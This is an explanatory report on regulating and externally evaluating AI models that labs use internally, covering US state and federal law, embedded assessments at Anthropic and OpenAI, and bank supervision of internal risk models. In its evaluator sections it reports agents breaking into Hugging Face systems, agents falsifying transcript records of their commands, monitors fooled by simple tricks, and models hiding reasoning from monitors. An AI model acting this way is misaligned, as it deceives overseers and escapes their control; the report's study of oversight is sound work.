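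The report is mainly a guide to implementation, and its open questions suggest that the work is at an early stage. They include which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a safety framework should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents. The researchers want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could result from work like the Californian agent's.

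The report gives a more hopeful account of verification than Kwon and Casper, who found no independent mechanism in SB 53 for checking whether a company's summaries are accurate. Both views can be right if verification is still mostly an aim, as the Carnegie recommendations imply. One of the report's authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, both of which are among those the report advises.

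### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, closely resembles SB 53. It includes the same provision for quarterly summaries and also leaves "extensively" undefined. Kwon and Casper compared the two laws in January 2026 and identified where they differ.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
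| Registration of developers | None | Statement to the Department of Financial Services, renewed every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff responsible for critical-incident risk | None in the act |
| Independent check on summaries | None | None |

The RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It would not cover the Californian company unless, for example, staff in a Manhattan office used the agent. In that case, before the work in New York began, the company would have to register with the department that also supervises the state's banks and insurers.

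Illinois has gone further by requiring an annual third-party audit. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, lists both development and deployment among the activities that bring a company under the law, as Huxiu explains. The main disclosure duties still begin with deployment, and the law covers work inside the lab less directly, through the audit and risk assessments of internal use.

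How much the audit achieves will depend on its standard. If auditors compare a company's conduct with its own safety framework, they could find that it fully complied with a weak one. But they could still tell the state whether the company had done what it described, which neither California nor New York requires anyone to check.

### Federal law and the bills before Congress

Because no federal statute covers frontier AI, officials and litigants rely on general law. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands in October 2026 for documents on safety incidents. Bot Mutiny also mentions a nonprofit's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Both actions came after the companies had disclosed incidents. The commission would have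 less reason to ask about a model that no consumer had used and that had caused no known trouble.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and model weights, which is far more than California gets. Kwon and Casper think this power might cover a model that a company uses only for internal research, if such research counts as use "in interstate or foreign commerce". But the bill defines deployment narrowly, so its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves its developer's custody. The Californian company could therefore refuse to cooperate and keep using its agent without breaking the ban.

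*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early that month. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. As described, the act would not require the Californian company to get approval, because the company never releases the agent. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on internal use would probably depend on how the regulator used its powers to evaluate and block models.

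The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, seems the most useful of the three for internal models. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so they would not have to wait for a release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which seems to cover the Hugging Face break-in whether or not the model responsible was a product. However, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, twice as long as the Californian company used its agent.

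### Testing the three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared American and European rules and identified three gaps. The scope of the rules is unclear, checks happen at fixed points although internal systems keep changing, and regulators do not know which internal models exist.

State lawmakers have made the most progress on the first gap. In California and New York, a company can no longer argue that the law doesn't cover internal use, although it can still dispute when that use became extensive. In the EU, even a company whose model is clearly covered keeps a good deal of discretion. The Code of Practice lets signatories define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. Kwon and Casper warn that a company might classify its internal environment as lower-risk and apply weaker safeguards there. Any definition will leave some uncertainty, because testing and use overlap.

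Systems that keep changing are a harder problem. Suppose the Californian company sends an accurate summary at the end of March. In April it trains the agent further on the company's private code. In May it lets the agent start training runs by itself, and by June several versions with different tools are working together. None of these changes seems large on its own. SB 53 leaves the company to decide which modifications are substantial enough to require new disclosures, so officials might first learn of these changes from a summary at the end of June.

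The EU's Code comes closer to solving this, because it ties new assessments to changes in what a model can do. For instance, a provider that gives a model more tools may have to update its Model Report. But the provider decides whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier argument that the model is safe, and it can judge each small change separately. The annual audit in Illinois would be even slower. The company might retire its agent before the auditors arrived, leaving them to work from whatever logs it had kept.

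To show that a law covers an internal model, officials need information about the model that often only the company has. New York's register partly solves this problem by identifying which companies to watch, but it does not list the models those companies use internally or describe their capabilities.

An EU rule could give officials an earlier warning. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission expects providers to estimate this before a large training run begins. If this rule had applied to the Californian model, officials would have been alerted before any employee used it. But the Commission's FAQ describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", so a company that plans no release can argue that it doesn't have to notify anyone.

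Even when officials know about a model, they depend largely on the company's description of it. California and New York require summaries but not the test results or incident logs behind them. METR's reviewers could compare Anthropic's public report with examples it left out, but a California official with three quarterly summaries would have no such material. The AI Office can demand more documents and test a model itself, but only if the AI Act applies to that model.

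## What can outside evaluators see inside AI labs today?

Most of what outsiders know about internal models comes from private evaluators whom the labs have let in, because the law gives officials so little access. In March 2026, that access consisted of one person working at Anthropic for three weeks. By late November, OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations, and the heads of both companies had promised evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The labs still choose the evaluators and decide what they can see, and one of OpenAI's new agreements bars the evaluators from publishing results on models that the company uses only internally.

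### Testing through an interface

Most outside evaluators test a model without entering the lab, through an application programming interface (API) that lets them send it tasks and read its answers. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems.

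Tests run through an API can show what a model is able to do. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can copy its own weights to another server when asked. Whether the lab's agents could do this in daily use depends on which servers they can reach, whether a monitor watches them there, and how soon somebody reads the alert. The evaluator can't learn any of this through the API.

Albert Ziegler leads AI work at the security company XBOW, which has had early access to unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He makes the same distinction in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story. He says testers may need to see the model's instructions, tools, permissions, security controls and logs to judge whether a whole system is dangerous. Even then, the danger may appear only under a combination of conditions they never triggered.

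An embedded assessment is meant to supply this missing information by giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a lab's systems, staff and documents, usually while they work in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines the right level of access as that given to employees who assess similar risks, or to senior alignment researchers.

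With such access, outsiders can check what a lab reports about its own monitoring. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of agent traffic went unmonitored, yet its monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders can also follow a model through training. While OpenAI was training its o3 model to be more capable, the rate at which its written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research suggesting that signs of scheming can grow during training and then become hidden because the model learns to phrase its reasoning innocently. Someone who receives only the finished model may not see them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier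 in development.

The two methods differ partly in degree. Evaluators who work remotely can also interview staff and ask for documents, and a lab could build them a copy of its internal systems. But they would struggle to confirm that the copy was accurate, and the lab would have to keep updating it. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR used an arrangement somewhere in between: it saw private information from four companies but disclosed only the parts each company approved.

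Working on site can also be safer for the lab. Remote testers need credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who steals them gets the same access. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that in March attackers stole one of METR's keys for public models. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a stolen key to an unreleased model would have been more serious.

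### The first assessments inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. The system missed some agent activity entirely, and simple tricks could fool the monitors. METR thought some of these flaws would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

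The published account does not mention any test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, and Anthropic has said it hasn't extensively evaluated human review of alerts. Human review failed at OpenAI in the weeks before the July break-in at Hugging Face, when on-call staff let the test continue despite an alert.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar exercise at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. One evaluator came from METR and the other from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had access to OpenAI's internal code and documents and to the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wanted to know how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable or evade the monitoring. They found new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page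 report.

OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The evaluators also examined the system only as it stood on July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it. METR published its account in October, so the findings described the system as it had been three months earlier.

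The third engagement was the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor carried it out. They planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six. OpenAI gave them roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, far more than three people could read, so the investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents were often unreliable, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits.

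The investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, the agents had made the recorded commands differ from what they actually did. The investigators asked OpenAI for a fuller set of transcripts, but they could not question the model or inspect infrastructure data directly, so they had to reconstruct the incident from records that OpenAI supplied.

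### What Amodei and Altman promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier labs host independent evaluators long-term, and said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to do so. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk team and could publish their findings with limited redactions. Amodei pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

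Anthropic has carried out at least part of its pledge. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the arrangement in October. The terms of publication have also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, whom it engaged before announcing the new access. For the November review of automated research, Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether any findings depended significantly on it.

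OpenAI now says its own programme fulfils a "White House Accord". This appears to be the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September after a meeting with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and "robust internal controls". It is part of a self-regulatory approach, so the government has no obvious way to enforce it.

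A company could keep a promise of independent audits while giving outsiders much less access than an employee has. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI has plausibly met the accord but has not met Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning the pledge, and worries that it is backing away from the stronger commitment.

### Seven choices behind "employee-like access"

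An assessment depends heavily on details that the phrase "employee-like access" doesn't specify. Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices that a lab and its evaluators have to make.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of agents; limits on what agents can do; model alignment | At least these three areas |
| How to gather information | Systems; staff; documents | All three, with the access of comparable employees |
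| How long to stay | A fixed period; a flexible period; continuously | Continuously |
| When to assess | When the lab chooses; periodically; after certain events; unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or material changes |
| Terms | Access rights; security rules; independence; legal protections | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What to publish | Nothing; a statement that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
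| Where to take serious concerns | No formal route; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; a government | The senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government if both fail |

The researchers recommend that evaluators stay continuously because internal systems change quickly. Evaluators can find a flaw during a three-week visit, but they can't tell whether the fix still works after the lab has retrained its agents and given them new tools. If a lab can't yet host evaluators all year, the researchers would accept periodic reviews with follow-ups after incidents, but only as an interim measure.

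They want evaluators to combine sources because each one has gaps. Documents may describe a safeguard as its designers intended it, while the engineer who runs it knows where it fails. A direct test may uncover a fault the engineer missed. If a lab refuses a request for information, it should give the evaluators a specific reason. Labs should also publish a plan listing which of the evaluators' recommendations they will adopt.

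Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment that has tested the limits on agents, such as sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. Labs may resist such a test because a description of the sandbox would help an attacker. Judging whether today's alignment methods will work on future models may be harder still, since the evaluators would need to be about as skilled as the lab's senior researchers. One of the paper's suggestions is to ask technical staff whether they expect current methods to still be reliable in three, six and twelve months.

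The researchers also take the labs' worries seriously. Evaluators will pick up trade secrets, sometimes just by overhearing a conversation, and could later work for a competitor. A cooling-off period before they can take such a job would help, as it does for some senior bank examiners. Legal exposure is harder to address. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an evaluator's notes. While assessments remain voluntary, a lab can avoid this risk by refusing evaluators.

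### What OpenAI signed in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. OpenAI offers them some of the resources that its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs.

Apollo Research has the broadest brief. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether OpenAI's monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. In the first stage, the team will have access to selected models, including unreleased ones, as well as training data, monitoring systems and behaviour that the monitors have flagged.

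OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within agreed limits, and can sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring results. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitors.

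Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

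*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a pilot run by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will check how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting flaws in a task. Such checks are needed because a lab's own tests can miss serious problems. Charnock and colleagues mention an Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, even though Anthropic's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment in it.

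Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the model's unedited reasoning, but it is allowed to publish results only on released models. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found a serious fault in an internal model, the committee would learn about it, but regulators and the public might not.

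This restriction allows much less detailed public reporting than Charnock and colleagues recommend. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access, although Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says its current access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

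Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. These terms might well deter an engineer from raising a worry about an internal model.

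OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This may be true of the systems they study, but the restrictions matter more for problems that nobody thought to include in the agreement.

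There are already signs that the limits could affect the results. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale's researchers said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

### Evaluators who cannot stop anything

Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, objected to Amodei's comparison with banking. According to 凤凰网, Hill points out that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity and, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators in Amodei's plan could investigate and report, but could not stop a lab from training or releasing a model. Hill thinks that if the lab also picks the evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, they look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic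 could set up without government help.

Hill thinks power alone would not be enough. Bank examiners work within a detailed legal framework, but AI has no equivalent rules on what labs must not do or what should happen after a serious finding.

Ziegler accepts that evaluators have no veto, but argues that they can still force a company to make an informed decision, because it can no longer claim to be unaware of a risk they have documented. OpenAI's statement that it fixed the vulnerabilities found over the summer gives this some support. But OpenAI chose to fix them, and the public has only its word that the fixes work. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said that AI companies can't mark their own homework and that Anthropic wants to work with the government on a solution.

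Hill is right that none of these arrangements amounts to supervision, because the evaluators can't demand information or act on what they find. Their work is closer to an audit, but Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic audits at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that it qualifies as one. She says an audit should lead to a judgement with consequences, and calls an audit that changes nothing "audit washing". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a lab's decisions.

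### Conflicts of interest

Some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work for METR.

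METR says that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a lab are well suited to evaluating its models.

These replies deal fairly well with the suspicion that money buys a favourable report, but not with the fact that the lab chooses the evaluator. An evaluator that expects to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, whoever pays its staff. Raji credits METR with being very open about its contract for the Hugging Face investigation, but says the contract also shows how far OpenAI controlled the scope and what METR could publish. Raji wants a body independent of the companies to decide which evaluators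 are qualified, what they can examine and who must receive their findings.

Christina Ho, a former member of the US board that oversees company auditors, notes that accounting has a similar conflict because clients pay their auditors. Lawmakers responded by making auditors liable for their work. She sees a second difficulty in AI, which is that few people have the expertise to check the systems as well as the company's procedures. A regulator that excluded everyone with ties to a lab might have few candidates left.

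### Government testers

Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by sending their own experts. Britain has its AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both bodies. It also said its outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates.

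Government tests can produce findings that matter for internal use. OpenAI and the British institute reported in 2026 that OpenAI's Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and better at controlling the reasoning it did write. Labs rely on that reasoning to monitor their agents. In METR's tests, monitors caught 80% of the bad behaviour on average when they could read an agent's reasoning, and 52% when they could not. But a government tester who learns that a model can hide its reasoning doesn't know how well the lab's own monitors would work on that model.

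In the United States, AI labs still give the government access to their models voluntarily. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI would comply with an executive order from President Trump setting up pre-release reviews. Later that month, OpenAI agreed to give the government a preview of its latest models, according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026). The White House completed a framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

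The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers models that a lab keeps for itself. OpenAI committed in June to a review before release. A lab could fully honour such a commitment without ever showing the government a model it did not intend to release, like OpenAI's Internal Model 1.

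## How do bank supervisors approve a risk model that only the bank uses?

A large bank needs its supervisor's permission to use its own risk model to set its capital requirement, even though no customer will ever use the model. A bank that wants to avoid this scrutiny can use a standard formula instead, which usually results in a higher requirement.

Supervisors have two main ways to judge a bank's internal risk model. They can compare its predictions with actual results, which works fairly well for trading, where results arrive every day. For loans, where defaults are rare, they rely more on inspecting how the bank built the model and what the bank uses it for.

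### Why regulators accepted banks' own models

The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors from major economies agree on common standards that each country then writes into its own law. In April 1993 the committee proposed a standard formula for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in prices such as interest rates, exchange rates and share prices. Banks asked to use their own models instead, according to the committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996). The committee proposed this option in 1995 and adopted it in January 1996, and its members had until the end of 1997 to apply it.

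Regulators had their own reasons to let banks use their own models. *Basel III C* (McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick, 2014) explains that a fixed formula might discourage banks from developing their own risk management, because they could treat meeting the formula as enough. A bank's own model typically produced a lower capital requirement, which gave banks a reason to invest in one. *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy* (Weber, 2010) presents the change as an attempt to close an information gap. By the 1990s, banking had become so complex that regulators struggled to tell how much risk a bank was taking, and the bank's own model was the best description available.

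Weber argues that relying on banks' own models left regulators open to capture by the banks. McNamara and colleagues quote Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, who called this reliance "a subsidy to complexity" that made risk harder to monitor.

The committee set conditions meant to limit the danger. A bank needed its supervisor's explicit approval, had to meet standards for risk management and stress testing, and had to be able to run its model on a test portfolio if the supervisor asked. Basel II, the next major revision of the standards, also let banks use their own estimates for credit risk, the risk that borrowers will not repay.

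### From value at risk to a capital requirement

The 1996 rule uses value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, the bank should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100, but VaR doesn't measure how much more.

A bank can calculate VaR by estimating from past data how much each price tends to move and how closely prices move together. McNamara and colleagues give the example of an American company that owns a foreign government bond. The company loses money if interest rates rise, which lowers the bond's price, or if the foreign currency weakens. Suppose the VaR is $3 million for interest rates and $4 million for the currency. If the two losses always came together, the combined VaR would be $7 million. If they were unrelated, the usual formula would give √(3²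 + 4²) = $5 million, because large losses on both would rarely fall on the same day. Assuming the losses are unrelated, rather than that they always come together, therefore lowers the VaR by more than a quarter for the same bond.

The committee first planned to make banks simply add up their VaR figures for broad categories such as interest rates and exchange rates. The final rule let banks account for correlations between categories if the supervisor was satisfied that the bank measured those correlations soundly.

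For the capital requirement, a bank had to calculate VaR every day at the 99% level, using at least a year of past data and price moves over ten trading days. It could estimate the ten-day figure by multiplying a one-day VaR by √10, or about 3.2. The rule then set the requirement as follows:

Capital = the larger of (a) yesterday's VaR and (b) (3 + k) × the average VaR of the past 60 trading days

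The "plus factor", k, is a penalty between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the model has predicted losses. If the average VaR is $100 million and k is 0, the bank needs $300 million of capital for market risk. Yesterday's VaR sets the requirement only if it is more than three times the average, for example after a sudden jump in the bank's trading.

Many banks thought a multiplier of 3 was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier at all. The committee replied that the multiplier was needed to turn one day's VaR into a cushion against losses that build up over a long period of bad markets. It also listed weaknesses that even a carefully built model would have. Extreme price moves happen more often than the standard bell curve implies, past correlations can break down, and VaR usually ignores trading within the day.

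### How backtesting works

Supervisors adjust k through backtesting, which compares a model's past predictions with the actual results. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) requires banks to count exceptions, the days on which the actual loss exceeded the VaR prediction. Banks repeat the count every quarter, using about 250 trading days of results.

The capital formula uses ten-day VaR, but the backtest uses one-day VaR because a trading bank may hold a very different portfolio ten days later. Even one day's result can mislead, because fees from customers may hide a trading loss and traders may buy and sell after the model makes its prediction. The committee therefore urged banks to test the model against both their actual results and the results they would have had if they had left the portfolio unchanged overnight and through the next day.

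A sound 99% model should produce 2.5 exceptions in 250 days on average, but luck can produce more or fewer. If each day is independent of the others, the number of exceptions follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly x exceptions is:

P(x) = C(250, x) × pˣ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ˣ

Here p is the chance of an exception on any one day, and C(250, x) is the number of ways to choose x days from 250. For a sound model, p is 1%, so the chance of a year with no exceptions is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. For a model whose VaR covers only 98% of days, p is 2%. The table shows the committee's penalties and how often each model would receive them.

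| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | k | Multiplier | Chance for a sound 99% model | Chance for a 98% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 0 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Yellow | 0.40 | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 0.50 | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 0.65 | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.85 | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

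A sound model has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck, while a 98% model has a 43.9% chance of staying in it. Moving the boundary to reduce one error would increase the other. If supervisors allowed up to six exceptions, they would wrongly suspect 1.4% of sound models but pass 76.4% of the 98% models.

If trading results follow a bell curve, a 99% VaR is about 14% larger than a 98% VaR and nearly 25% larger than a 97% VaR. The committee used the 14% figure to set the first penalty. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model's VaR covers losses on 98% of days instead of 99%, and raising the multiplier from 3 to about 3.4 roughly makes up the difference.

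In the yellow zone, the supervisor should normally apply the penalty unless the bank can show that its model is fundamentally sound. If an overseas office caused exceptions because it reported its positions incorrectly, the model missed risks the bank was taking, and the penalty should apply. The supervisor can be lenient if the exceptions occurred because markets moved more than anyone expected. In the red zone, the penalty should be automatic except in extraordinary circumstances, such as a sudden change in the markets that causes many exceptions at once. The supervisor should also investigate and make the bank start improving the model immediately. If the problems are severe, the supervisor can withdraw permission to use the model.

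### Why understating risk can still pay

This power to withdraw permission matters because the penalties alone don't remove the incentive to understate risk. For example, a bank whose true average VaR is 100 needs capital of 3 × 100 = 300 if its model is accurate and it receives no penalty. If its model reports half the true VaR, it needs only 4 × 50 = 200, a third less, even after the supervisor puts the model in the worst category and applies the maximum penalty.

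The saving arises because k cannot exceed 1, which caps the multiplier at 4. A bank with a true VaR of 100 would need capital of 300 if it reported accurately, so even at the maximum multiplier it needs less capital if it reports a VaR below 75. If results follow a bell curve, a bank that reports 75 instead of 100 will have about ten exceptions a year, just enough to reach the red zone. The maximum penalty therefore roughly cancels the benefit of understating VaR by a quarter, but only partly offsets a larger understatement.

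The supervisor would easily notice the model that halves VaR. On the same assumption, that model would produce about 31 exceptions a year, while a sound model would almost never produce even ten. The bank's multiplier would be no higher for 31 exceptions than for ten, but the prospect of losing permission to use the model could deter the bank. If the standard formula gave a requirement of 400, losing permission would raise the bank's requirement from 200 to 400.

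A small understatement is harder to detect. The 98% model in the table would report a VaR of about 88 instead of 100. If the supervisor applied every penalty in the table, the bank's capital requirement would average a little over 290, compared with about 305 for the sound model, which sometimes incurs penalties by chance. The understatement would lower the requirement by only about 4%, but in more than two years out of five the bank would stay in the green zone and the supervisor would have no statistical reason to question the model.

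### Estimating losses on loans

For loans, a bank's models produce estimates of three quantities. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank would then lose. The exposure at default is the amount the borrower would owe at that point. Multiplying them gives the expected loss:

Expected loss = PD × LGD × exposure at default

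McNamara and colleagues reproduce historical data in which lenders who held no collateral, but had first claim among such lenders, recovered an average of 51.13% of what they were owed. That implies a loss given default (LGD) of about 49%. For a $10 million loan to a company with a 1% annual chance of default, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.49 × $10 million = $49,000 a year.

Banks should cover expected losses with the interest they charge and the money they set aside, and hold capital for years when losses are much worse than expected. Regulators supply the formula that turns a bank's estimates into a capital requirement, but the bank can still lower the requirement by lowering its estimates. In the simpler version of this approach, banks estimate only the probability of default (PD) for most business loans, and regulators set the other values. In the advanced version, banks also estimate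 the share of the loan they would lose in a default (LGD). Halving the LGD estimate for a healthy loan halves the capital it requires.

Such estimates are much harder to test than VaR. Suppose a bank has 500 large corporate borrowers, each with a true default probability of 0.2% a year, but its model estimates 0.1%. Over five years, the bank should expect five defaults and the model would predict 2.5, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so results from five good years may be of little use in predicting defaults in the next bad one. A supervisor might need decades of results to test the model convincingly.

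### From application to decision

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, starts with how a bank has used its model. Its current guide to internal models requires a first-time applicant to have used a broadly compliant rating system to manage risk and approve loans for at least three years (ECB, 2026). A rating system includes the model and the data, procedures and computer systems around it. The bank therefore uses its model in ordinary business well before the model affects its capital requirement.

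The application takes months to prepare. The ECB's *Internal model investigations* asks banks to confirm their intended application date at least four months ahead and send a preliminary package at least two months ahead. The bank's documents should let a qualified outsider understand the model and rebuild it. The bank also keeps a register of its models that lists each one's owner, scope, approval date, main weaknesses and any restrictions on its use.

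Investigators then examine the model in an "internal model investigation". They look at the loans or trades that the model covers and assess how well it predicts risk, including in hypothetical and historical market conditions. They also check the data and computer systems and, where possible, challenge the model's results. According to the ECB's *Public consultation on a draft guide to on-site inspections*, investigators do this work on the bank's premises within a set period, and their findings describe the bank as it was then.

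Supervisors, rather than the investigators, draft the final decision. The ECB's Supervisory Board then endorses it, and the Governing Council, the ECB's highest decision-making body, adopts it by not objecting. Approval can come with conditions. In a decision on delegating such work, the ECB (2021) notes that supervisory decisions may contain obligations for the bank with deadlines, which the ECB can extend on request. The ECB can therefore approve a model with known faults and require the bank to correct them.

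After approving a model, the ECB continues to monitor it and can start another investigation on its own initiative. Banks must also have the model checked by people who did not build it (model validation), and internal auditors review the validators' work.

### The use test

The "use test" is meant to stop a bank from building one model to persuade its supervisor and another to make its decisions. Under EU law, the ratings and loss estimates used to calculate a bank's capital requirement must also play an essential role in its risk management, loan approvals, internal capital allocation and corporate governance.

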